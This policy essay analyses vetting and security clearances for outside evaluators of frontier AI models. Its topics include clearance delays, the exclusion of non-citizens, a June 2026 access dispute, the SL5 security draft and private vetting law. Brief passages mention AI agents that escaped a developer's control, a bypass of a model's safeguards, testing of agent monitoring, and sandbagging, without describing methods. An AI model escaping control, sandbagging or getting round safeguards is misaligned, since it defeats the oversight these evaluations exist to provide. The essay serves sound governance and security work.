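None of this protects ideas. An evaluator who couldn't memorize a terabyte of weights could easily remember a training method they overheard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's work on weights, examines how to protect the valuable techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

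The case for vetting is therefore stronger for protecting ideas than for protecting weights, since output limits don't apply to conversations. Even here, vetting would be only a partial remedy, because entirely loyal employees may still let information slip in casual conversation or at conferences, which participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study considered a major risk. The researchers put more weight on compartmentalization, which means giving each person only part of the information, and include government-standard vetting only at the top two of their five security levels.

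### Deterrence and later checks

So far the calculation has treated vetting as a single decision to accept or reject someone. Defenders of vetting can fairly reply that much of the benefit comes after someone is accepted. If the prospect of monitoring and prosecution deterred half of the would-be thieves, it would prevent as many thefts as the screening in the example, without rejecting any honest candidates.

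Developers can get some of this deterrence without clearances. Ding's conviction under trade-secret law did not depend on a clearance. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute theft. A government investigation adds penalties for lying on the forms. Neither measure will do much to deter a foreign agent who expects to leave the country before anyone discovers the theft.

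After they are hired, people may also get into debt, become angry with their employer or meet a recruiter. Continuous vetting has some chance of detecting this, but colleagues may notice sooner. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of removing information, others had seen worrying behavior before the arrest. Teixeira's superiors had warned him about his handling of intelligence, but he kept his access and went on leaking. Such warnings are useful only if someone is authorized and willing to suspend access.

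Help from counterintelligence agencies may be the hardest part of government vetting for a private company to replace. An agency may know that a consultancy offering an evaluator well-paid work is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which no commercial background check would reveal. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which proposes its own graded vetting for developers' staff, acknowledges that companies may need government involvement to protect themselves against the most capable states.

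Some threats call for much simpler checks. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs in the United States. Meeting a new evaluator in person and checking their passport would make this much harder, and would take an afternoon instead of six months.

Deep vetting also produces records that are themselves a target for theft. According to RAND, hackers based in China used a credential taken from a government subcontractor to steal tens of millions of records from the SF-86, the US clearance questionnaire. The answers are roughly what a foreign intelligence service would want to know before trying to recruit someone. A developer that collected the same details about its evaluators would have to protect them almost as carefully as its weights.

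### Evaluators beside the developer's own staff

Outside evaluators are a small part of the insider risk at a large developer. Suppose a developer let 100 people run their own code on the weights, which is RAND's limit, and six of them were evaluators, as many as METR has inside Anthropic. If all 100 were equally likely to steal the weights, the evaluators would account for 6% of the risk. Screening that caught half of the thieves among the evaluators would reduce the total risk by 3%, while the same screening for all 100 people would halve it.

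Evaluators may be more or less likely to steal weights than the developer's employees. They usually own no shares in the developer and may leave after a few weeks, so they have less to lose. But an evaluator caught stealing would probably never work for another developer, and the scandal could destroy the evaluator's organization. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

A foreign intelligence service might also find evaluators easier to approach than a developer's own staff. A large developer can afford a department to investigate suspicious contacts, whereas METR, an evaluator, hired a security lead only after its incidents in 2026. A developer worried about this could give evaluators the same training as its own staff and a person to call when a stranger offers them consulting work.

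## How many evaluators vetting would exclude or delay

Nobody keeps a register of the people who can evaluate a frontier AI model, but a few hundred outside evaluators worldwide is a reasonable guess. The whole field of AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research, and only some of those workers were outside evaluators. Outside evaluators also work for few organizations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Developers had run 68% of the evaluations themselves, and different developers often used the same outside organizations.

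Other people could learn the work. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, an article from a think tank that argues for skilled immigration, gives estimates of the US AI workforce from 40,300 to about 285,000, depending on who counts as an AI worker. But few of those people have tested whether a model would commit sabotage or help someone make a bioweapon. Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the supply further. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other experts with shares take part, because excluding them all could leave too few experts.

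The share of this pool that vetting would remove depends mainly on whether vetting requires a US government clearance. The estimates in this section assume that it does.

### Non-citizens

Only US citizens can hold a clearance, though non-citizens are in rare cases granted a Limited Access Authorization. The most important number is therefore the share of evaluators who are not US citizens, and no published figure exists for it. The nearest figures cover larger groups, and most are based on birthplace or education instead of citizenship.

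About 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a finding by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Lawfare reports that about 70% of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers are foreign-born, and EIG reports that foreigners make up about 70% of those studying full-time for graduate degrees in AI-related subjects in the United States.

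These figures agree mostly by coincidence, because they cover different people. The first two include immigrants who have become citizens, and the first also includes Americans with foreign degrees, so both overstate the share who could not hold a clearance. The figure for graduate students is closer to a count of non-citizens, since most students from abroad are on visas, but it covers people at the start of their careers.

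A clearance requirement would still matter a great deal for recruitment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions hiring researchers "out of top PhD programs", where many of the candidates are foreign. Brundage and colleagues want to train graduate students, postdocs and professors as auditors, and doubt that the pool can grow quickly enough without them. The requirement would rule out most of the students they hope to recruit.

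### The June 2026 dispute over foreign staff

In June 2026, a US government order briefly cut off one developer's foreign employees from two of its new models, as a clearance rule would cut off foreign evaluators. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

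Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, which they thought could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

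The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30 without settling what would happen to future models. Its legal authority to impose them also remained doubtful. Export-control experts told Reuters that companies generally provide AI models through remote access, which the regulations do not control. If that is right, a foreign evaluator who only sends prompts to a server may need no license for the model itself. But Just Security argues that a model's output can itself be controlled technology, so testing a model's knowledge of chemical or nuclear weapons could release controlled information to the evaluator.

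Just Security, citing The Information, reports that before the Anthropic letter, officials considered a broader restriction that would have barred foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models, and that industry objections kept it out of the June executive order on AI. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) reports second-hand that after the letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued for hiring the best people from anywhere in the world.

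Just Security argues for vetting foreign staff instead of excluding them. Defense and semiconductor companies have long used technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Under such a plan, an AI company would check only most employees' immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. It would ask people who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations about regular travel to countries of concern, contact with those countries' agents, and business ties there. It would reserve its most thorough investigations for the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards.

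This rule is better than a ban because it screens for the factors that nationality only roughly indicates. A Canadian who has never worked outside Toronto would pass, while an American with an undisclosed Chinese employer might not. The rule would still miss a trained agent with a clean record. People of some nationalities would also face limits regardless of their conduct. US arms-export rules set a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects that companies may have to keep them out of certain weapons evaluations. That could exclude many people, since 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, though not all of them are Chinese citizens or live in the United States.

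The proposed plan would also have companies log what people ask a model and what it answers. This is sensible for employees, but for outside evaluators it conflicts with the European code, which bars developers from storing or analyzing test prompts without the evaluators' permission. That rule is meant to stop developers from training models to pass the tests. A developer that wants both protections could have a third party hold the logs.

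Political pressure to restrict foreigners continued after June. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) covers an effort by Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee to limit Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories, which received more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports that Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger guardrails on AI, proposed both measures in October. Depending on which visas the group means, the restrictions could reduce the number of people able to check compliance with the safety rules it wants.

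Some researchers never apply for a visa or a clearance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found, from limited data, that a larger share of talented Chinese AI researchers seem to be staying in China. It also describes long visa delays for those who want to study in America.

### Evaluators based abroad

A US clearance rule would exclude almost everyone at the UK AI Security Institute, along with evaluators at European universities and companies. That would remove a substantial source of testing. The institute was among the organizations that spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. After June 12, its foreign testers would have needed a license to examine the flaw that had prompted the government's order.

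RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that treating access as a matter of US national security shuts out all other countries and gives their governments a reason to rely on open models, including Chinese ones. The exclusion would cover the European Union, whose AI Office has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models and can appoint independent experts to do so. EU law could therefore require a US developer to give European inspectors access that a US rule forbids.

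The unpublished White House testing framework may add another obstacle. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Refusals and people who never apply

Officials refuse about 2% of US clearance cases, and probably a larger share of first-time applicants. Even AI evaluators who are citizens may do somewhat worse than average, because more of them are likely to have family abroad.

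Deterrence is harder to estimate because people who never apply leave no record. No survey seems to have asked AI evaluators whether they would seek a clearance. The best evidence about comparable technical staff comes from Huawei's inspection centre in Banbury. In a single year, two people on probation there left because of vetting, or 8% of a staff of about 25. Most of the 25 had already passed vetting, so the rate among new recruits must have been higher.

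An evaluator could reasonably decline vetting because the questionnaire is intrusive and completed forms have been stolen in the past. Some researchers object to working with military or intelligence agencies at all. Others may be willing but have an offer from a developer that pays more and does not require them to answer a government investigator's questions about their past.

### Waiting longer than the test lasts

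Contractors wait an average of 197 days for a Secret clearance, much longer than evaluations last. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now have days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. The White House framework allows the government up to 30 days. METR's *Updates* describes an embedded test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own AI agents that took three weeks, as long as METR's earlier visit to Anthropic.

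An evaluator who applied for a Secret clearance on June 26, 2026, the day METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, would receive it on January 9, 2027, at the average pace. Since June, METR has assessed Claude Opus 5.5 and tested OpenAI's monitoring. If either project had required the clearance, the evaluator could not have joined it.

Clearing people in advance is manageable for a stable team but a burden for a growing one. An organization that hires ten people a year, each of whom waits 197 days, will have between five and six people waiting at any time. If it employs 30 people, that is 18% of the staff. Banbury's auditors found about one in six staff uncleared in November 2014, which suggests the calculation is realistic.

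The wait would matter less if evaluators worked with a developer continuously. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues for testing during training because a misaligned model could already do harm inside the company. An evaluator with a two-year engagement could tolerate a six-month delay, though the developer would have to plan that far ahead.

### Organizations without a sponsor

To get a security clearance, even an American citizen with a clean record needs an employer with a facility clearance, and an evaluator that tests only commercial models usually has no one to sponsor it for a facility clearance. Even with a sponsor, a nonprofit whose director is a German citizen might have to change its management before its American staff could apply.

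The larger evaluators could afford the expense. METR raised around $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, enough to employ a security officer and keep specialists on the payroll while they wait for clearance. A five-person group funded by research grants could not afford this. Its members could join a cleared contractor, but the contractor would then choose their projects and might have developers among its customers.

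Losing these evaluators can also narrow the range of methods in use. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors partly because different organizations use different methods, which makes it less likely that they all miss the same fault. If three big firms get clearances and thirty small groups don't, the industry may have plenty of evaluators who use only a few methods.

### An estimate for 100 evaluators

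Take 100 qualified evaluators in the United States, of whom 45 are not citizens. A clearance requirement leaves 55. If officials refuse 2% of the citizens and another 13% decline to apply, about 47 remain. The 2% is the official refusal rate, while the 45 and the 13% are guesses. The other rows keep the 15% loss among citizens and change the number of non-citizens:

| Assumption about nationality | Non-citizens | Citizens | Evaluators left |
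|---|---|---|---|
| Few foreigners in the field | 20 | 80 | 68 |
| 70 born abroad, half of them now citizens | 35 | 65 | 55 |
| Starting assumption | 45 | 55 | 47 |
| 20 of the 100 work abroad, and 45% of the rest are non-citizens | 56 | 44 | 37 |
| Same share as among graduate students | 70 | 30 | 26 |

The second row is probably the best use of the published figures for people already working in America. It is calculated as if the 70% counted only people born abroad and half of them had become citizens, which is roughly the rate among all US immigrants. AI researchers tend to be recent arrivals, so the number of non-citizens could well be above 35. The last row is more plausible for a young organization that hires straight from universities.

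Nationality affects the result much more than character or willingness. With 45 non-citizens, cutting the loss among citizens from 15% to 2% would leave 54 evaluators instead of 47, while a 30% loss would leave about 38. A program that wants to keep more evaluators should therefore reconsider its citizenship rule before trying to make the questionnaire less unpleasant.

Delays and a lack of sponsors reduce the number further. If 18% of the 47 are waiting for a decision at any time, 38 are available. If a third of those work for organizations that can't find a sponsor, about 26 remain. The one-third figure is invented, and some of these people would change employers to get cleared. In the first six months of a new rule, the number would be far lower, because almost everyone would be waiting.

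An average also hides the loss of rare skills. Suppose only three people can perform a particular test, and each has a 47% chance of remaining eligible. There is then a 15% chance that none of them remains eligible. If a full assessment needs five such tests, each with a different three people, there is a 55% chance that at least one test has nobody left to run it. These figures hold only if the losses are independent. The risk would be higher for a technique that developed mainly in one foreign laboratory.

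### What cleared evaluators may publish

People given access to compartmented intelligence sign an agreement that requires prepublication review. For the rest of their lives, they must submit any writing that contains such intelligence, or that they have reason to believe derives from it, before showing it to anyone not authorized to see it. The government promises to respond within 30 working days. The standard nondisclosure agreement for ordinary classified information does not require this review, though its signers still may not reveal that information.

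The Supreme Court enforced the duty strictly in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information, but the court still let the government take his earnings from it.

An evaluator who has read intelligence about foreign hackers and later writes about a model's hacking ability might not be sure which ideas came from the intelligence, so the safe choice is to submit the draft for review. If METR and Redwood's August 26 report on OpenAI's escaped agents had needed the full 30 working days of review, it would have appeared on October 8, after METR's president had given the Senate written testimony about the incident.

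An evaluator's employer may not publish even unclassified information about a classified contract without the approval that the DD Form 254 requires. If a test uses classified questions, the detailed answers are likely to be classified too, so the public may learn only that a model passed, or nothing at all, as already happens with much government testing.

Evaluators already face limits on what they can publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR can negotiate better terms with a developer, and it later won the right to say when Anthropic had removed something, but it has much less power to negotiate with the government. A cleared evaluator working at a developer could need permission from both, and each might object to different parts of the report.

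### Revocation as pressure

A contractor's employee normally gets written reasons and a chance to reply before losing a clearance. Since 2025, President Trump has repeatedly bypassed that procedure to act against people and companies he regards as opponents.

The case closest to AI evaluation involves Chris Krebs, who led the federal cybersecurity agency CISA during the 2020 election and publicly rejected claims that the vote was rigged. On April 9, 2025, Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered officials to suspend the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs. The order named SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, so the immediate damage was limited, but Krebs resigned a week later. A similar order could have put an evaluation firm out of business if all its contracts required cleared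 staff.

Law firms came under similar pressure that spring. Trump ordered the suspension of clearances at Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and at several other firms. Paul Weiss reached an agreement with the White House that included $40 million of free legal work, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Four firms sued instead, and federal judges ruled for all four. The government appealed those rulings. In December 2025, another judge blocked the revocation of whistleblower lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance.

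These rulings offer some protection against retaliation, but suing takes months and costs money that few evaluators have. Judges also tend to defer to the executive branch on whether a person deserves a clearance. A small organization might well soften a report instead.

That temptation could arise in a dispute like the one in June. Anthropic had fallen out with the administration over military uses of its models, and the experts who signed the open letter sided with the company on a technical question. An evaluator whose staff needed clearances would have had to consider what happened to SentinelOne before signing. Clearances would mean that evaluators had to keep the government happy as well as developers, who can also punish them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that access is voluntary and "you have to stay on their good side".

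### What cleared specialists add

The argument for accepting these losses is strongest for weapons. The people who know best whether a model has given useful advice on building a nuclear bomb work with classified designs, and skill in machine learning does not replace that knowledge. Excluding half of the uncleared evaluators would do little harm to such a test, because none of them could judge the results.

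Their knowledge can also improve tests that other people run. In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, announced a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's technical staff build the filter from it without the clearances the specialists needed.

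Cyber evaluation has a similar need for secret information. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder test in which models attack serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would have to bid against Russia and North Korea. Some government agencies already hold such flaws and could let cleared evaluators use them, which would save the money and produce a test that was not in any model's training data. But the agency would have to keep the test off the developer's ordinary servers, or the test could reveal the flaw.

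Clearances might also persuade developers to grant access that they now refuse to everyone. RUSI says the reasonable arguments for graded access include vetting experts and giving those who pass models without guardrails. External evaluators had no white-box access to closed models at the start of 2026, so even one small cleared team with such access would be an improvement.

There is little evidence so far that developers are waiting for evaluators to get clearances. According to METR, four developers let it use their most capable internal models for its spring risk report. They apparently did so because of its reputation. Developers might trust an uncleared researcher who has kept their secrets for three years more than a cleared one they don't know.

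## Designing a vetting scheme for AI evaluators

A developer that vets evaluators itself can admit foreign nationals and doesn't have to wait for a government sponsor, so it can avoid most of the losses that a clearance rule would cause. But it then has to settle questions that regulations settle for clearance programs. In the order they would arise, these are which assets need vetted access, how deep the check should go, who decides, who hears appeals, whether other developers accept the result, and when access ends.

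### Which assets need vetted access

The level of vetting should depend on what an evaluator could copy or give away. An evaluator who only sends prompts through an interface can reveal little beyond the model's answers, while one who runs code on the systems that hold the weights could take the whole model if the limits on copying failed. Access to versions of the model without safeguards, monitoring code, incident records or training methods falls between these extremes.

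Training methods are the hardest of these to isolate. RAND points out that a company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, whereas the techniques behind them are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators physically separate from work unrelated to the assessment, and screening material before it leaves the company. Research centers that hold sensitive health data already screen outgoing material this way.

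A developer can often reduce the vetting an evaluator needs by limiting the evaluator's access. If the team can run the planned test through a reviewed interface, nobody on it needs direct access to the weights, so nobody needs the deepest check. The developer should therefore decide what access each person will have before sending out vetting questionnaires.

### Five levels for laboratory staff

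The fullest private model is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026. It aims at the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote it, wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Some of the people who would have to follow the standard helped write it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers at AI laboratories among the participants, and the draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer.

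The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, according to its access to protected models and critical systems:

| Level | Check | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months | Nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
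| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Also gives notice of travel and accepts two-person approval |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Also follows custodians' rules and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The form is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, but the company can check the answers only against sources a private body may lawfully use. The task force doubts that such checks would catch a well-trained agent, so it adds a rule that two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of whom must be a SenL-5 custodian.

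Computers that can access the protected models are kept in "Red Zones", rooms built to part of the SCIF standard. How much of the standard applies depends on whether the company fears only theft of the weights or also sabotage and the theft of training methods. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors to prevent anyone from following a colleague in. Two authorized people must be present at all times. A custodian must escort anyone below SenL-5.

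Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the room, whereas an official who doesn't work for the contractor approves a government SCIF. A security chief whose project is running late could therefore approve their own unfinished room. The task force itself lists the value of private self-certification as an open question, because it is unsure whether the practice provides meaningful assurance.

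The draft is written for laboratory staff and some suppliers, so a developer would have to adapt it for evaluators. One option is to treat evaluators as escorted visitors. Escorting an evaluator for three weeks of eight-hour days would take 120 hours of custodian time, and probably 240, since the room needs two authorized people. Another option is to clear the evaluator to SenL-5 for 15 days' work, with restrictions that continue after the job.

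The rules on software would cause more trouble. In the inner areas that hold the weights, the draft forbids interactive coding and requires the company to test and sign every program before it runs. A researcher who studies a model's internal activity usually tries something, looks at the result and changes the code. If each approval took a working day, a three-week visit would allow about 15 rounds of changes. An evaluator could get more from each round by submitting many variants at once, but only if they already had a good idea of what to look for.

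The most important open question is whether private vetting can be good enough at this level. The task force thinks companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. It also has not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens, which matters more for outside evaluators than for a defense contractor's staff.

### How much priority experts gave to deeper checks

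The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues bears on whether government help is worth the effort, since it ranks government-style background checks by cost-effectiveness. Its table lists them tenth, but an appendix shows that they scored eleventh, at 0.48. They moved up because the table omitted protocols for assessing the security of AI companies and systems, which scored 1.74.

The scores are rough. Fourteen workshop participants rated each proposal's importance, and seven other experts estimated the effort it would take. The organizers divided importance by effort and by the number of existing projects plus one. They counted the top importance rating as 100 points and the next as 10, so a few enthusiasts could raise a proposal's average a lot. Participants also disagreed more about background checks than about the average proposal. The ranking is evidence that government checks were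 not an obvious priority, but a slightly different panel could easily have moved them several places.

Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, model evaluation and auditing, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Irregular's researchers also helped design the study. RAND gave the disclosures to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The conflict of interest is more direct for the paper's recommendations on auditing and agent oversight than for those on background checks, although an established evaluation firm could gain from rules that kept smaller rivals out.

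The proposal concerns laboratory staff rather than evaluators. It includes a cheaper option than a clearance, a check for only a few risks, such as ties to foreign intelligence services. This narrower check would suit an evaluator with direct access to model weights better than a full investigation into their private life.

### What a private vetter may ask

A company can't copy the government's questionnaire in full because US employment law restricts several of the subjects that a clearance investigation covers, and California, where many developers are based, restricts more of them.

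Federal law generally forbids employers to ask about disabilities before making a job offer, and later medical questions must relate to the job. A private vetting scheme that copied the SF-86's mental health questions would therefore be legally risky. Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs. A company that buys a background report from an outside firm must get the person's written permission, and must give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

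California employers may not ask about criminal history on an initial job application (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, 2025). Since 2024, the state has also barred most employers from asking about past cannabis use, which can count against someone in a security clearance case. It restricts credit checks but allows them for some jobs, including those with access to trade secrets, so a developer could probably check the finances of someone who will handle model weights.

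Employers generally may not discriminate by national origin, or prefer citizens to green-card holders, unless a law or government contract requires it. A developer that rejected every evaluator born in China could therefore break the law. It would do better to ask everyone at the same level about current paid work for foreign governments, undisclosed employers and recent approaches by strangers offering consultancy. The company's lawyers should check export-control status separately, and only to find out whether someone needs a license.

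Evaluators usually work for another organization, so these employment rules may not all bind the developer. Following them anyway would be a small burden, and the evaluators' own employer has to obey them. The SL5 draft also lists California's privacy laws and an Illinois law on biometric data as possible obstacles to monitoring. In Illinois, for example, a developer needs each person's written consent to use a fingerprint reader on the door.

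Within these limits, a scheme could still have three levels of checks. The basic check would cover identity, work history and conflicts of interest, and include at least one in-person meeting. The middle check would add references, outside income and, where the law allows, criminal records. The deepest check would add an interview, questions about financial pressure and foreign ties, and a government name check if one were available. Evaluators who only send prompts would not have to complete a private equivalent of the SF-86, the US government's national security questionnaire.

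### Who decides

The developer is the simplest choice to do the vetting. It knows its systems, bears much of the loss from a theft and can act within days. But it could use vetting to reject critics. An evaluator who embarrassed the company last year might fail this year for unspecified "security reasons", and nobody outside could tell whether the reasons were real. Developers can already turn critics away, since they grant access voluntarily, but a formal scheme would make doing so look more respectable.

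The scheme would benefit from written grounds on which a developer can refuse an evaluator. A false statement on the vetting form or an undisclosed financial interest would be acceptable grounds, but past criticism of the company would not. The developer should also have to give its reason within a few days and publish how many people it refused.

The government has information that no company can buy. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for it to help:

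- It could give full clearances to laboratory staff whose work it considers of national interest, but only to US citizens.
- It could run a narrower investigation without granting a clearance and send the findings to the company, which would decide. This could include foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
- It could check names against security databases and return a simple pass or fail.

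The name check has precedents. Chemical plants once had to screen staff against a terrorist watchlist, and the program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. Port workers still undergo a similar check. A name check for AI evaluators would be faster than a security clearance and collect less private information, but Mitch and colleagues warn that old or incomplete records can wrongly flag people. Evaluators who were told only that they had failed would also have no specific finding to dispute.

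Letting the government alone decide would bring other problems. Evaluators could come under the kind of political pressure that clearance holders have faced since 2025, and the public might never learn the criteria. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The obvious agency for the job, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. That role might make it awkward for the agency to overrule a developer.

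An independent body would have less reason to exclude critics, but it would have to be created. The closest existing example may be AVERI, which promotes AI auditing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 and that it has already run a pilot. Demand for such a body should grow from January 1, 2028, when the Illinois audit law will start requiring developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors. But developers might pay for the body, and because the field is so small, many of its staff would have worked for one of them.

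Dividing the vetting among several parties is probably better than leaving it to one. The independent body could run the checks and approve people, using a government name check as one input for those who handle model weights. The developer could object to a particular person for stated reasons but could not choose the team. Most of this would work without a new law, although the body would have no power over a developer that refused to join.

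### How states accept nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long dealt with this sort of objection. Charnock and colleagues note that states must consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1972 model agreement, the director general sends the state an inspector's name, qualifications and nationality, and the state has 30 days to reply. If it objects, the agency proposes someone else. The state may also object after accepting an inspector. But the agency's board can take up repeated refusals that would impede inspections.

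An AI version could follow the same steps with shorter deadlines. The evaluation organization would propose a team and some reserves, and the developer would have five working days to object. If the developer objected to someone, the organization would propose another person with the same skill. If the developer then objected to a second candidate for the same task, the case would go to the independent body, and the final report would mention it.

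A state can seriously weaken inspections within the rules by rejecting only some of the inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, whom the International Atomic Energy Agency described as about a third of its most experienced core group for Iran. The agency's head condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. A developer could similarly accept four generalists and reject the only person who can detect sandbagging, so whoever reviews objections should consider which skills the team has lost as well as how many people.

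The comparison is limited because a developer that invites evaluators voluntarily can usually cancel the visit, while a state that refuses inspectors it accepted under a treaty can face an international dispute.

### Appeals and approvals from other developers

A rejected evaluator needs an appeal that is decided before the visit ends. The contract could name a person outside both organizations, and a deputy, and require a decision within five working days. The developer would have to supply its evidence and persuade that person that the risk justified the refusal. If the evidence came from an intelligence agency, someone with a clearance might have to read it, but the evaluator should at least learn the general nature of the concern.

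Government vetting officials make mistakes, as the faulty statements of reasons in US clearance cases show. A private vetter with less experience and no legal staff would probably make more.

A company's own safety board could hear appeals if nobody else were available. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending serious unresolved findings to bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and these bodies could also hear vetting disputes. They are closer to the developer than an outside arbitrator would be, so the evaluation organization should keep the right to say publicly that it disagreed.

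Developers would save a good deal of work if they accepted the same vetting results. If five evaluators each examined models at four companies, separate vetting would require 20 questionnaires, held in four places where they could be stolen. With shared vetting, the independent body would hold five files and tell each developer only the level a person had passed and the date. Each company would still check for conflicts of interest, since an evaluator can own shares in one developer and not another, and sign its own nondisclosure agreement with each evaluator.

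An approval should also expire. The SL5 draft calls for repeat checks on weight custodians every 13 months, and a developer could reasonably accept another company's deep check for about a year. A body that regularly supplied reports on these checks would probably fall under the federal law on background reports, which lets people see their files and dispute mistakes. Complying would add administrative work but give evaluators rights they might not otherwise have.

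### When access ends

Every permission should have an end date that the developer's systems enforce automatically. Access should end earlier if the person changes jobs, finishes the task or breaks the rules. A developer that suspects theft needs the power to suspend an account immediately. To stop the developer from using that power to end an inconvenient inquiry, the contract should require it to tell the independent body about any suspension within a day. The contract should also require the evaluators to report any suspension that affected their findings.

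Some schemes restrict a person's next job. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners may not accept paid work for a year from a bank they supervised, and senior auditors must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client. These rules protect independence, because people may go easy on a future employer. A ban on joining the developer's competitors would instead protect secrets, which evaluators still know after their work ends. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under a strict ban could pose less risk of passing on secrets than the developer's own staff, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

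A year is probably long enough for most training methods. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, everyone will need only about 35% as much after a year. By then a stolen technique would often have lost much of its advantage.

Such a ban may be hard to impose by contract. California voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, whereas the rule for bank examiners is a federal statute. The SL5 draft's restrictions on departing custodians could run into the same obstacle. A developer can decline to hire its own evaluators for a year. To keep them from joining rivals, the evaluation organization could offer to keep them on the payroll, away from sensitive work, until their knowledge was out of date. That would be expensive for someone who visited for three weeks, so the period should depend on what the person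 saw.

Rotating evaluators between visits also helps keep them independent, but each newcomer needs vetting and time to learn the systems. Charnock et al. offer a less demanding alternative, in which the evaluators' coworkers who are not embedded at the developer periodically review the findings. They also favor disclosing and managing conflicts of interest over excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, since few people have the right skills.

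### Five evaluators for three weeks

Suppose an evaluation organization sends five people to an AI developer in California from March 1 to March 19, 2027, to find out whether the developer's newest model hides dangerous abilities and whether the developer's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. Three of the five are US citizens, one is an Indian citizen with a green card, and one is a Canadian citizen on a work visa.

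| Evaluator | Task | Access | Check | Room | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
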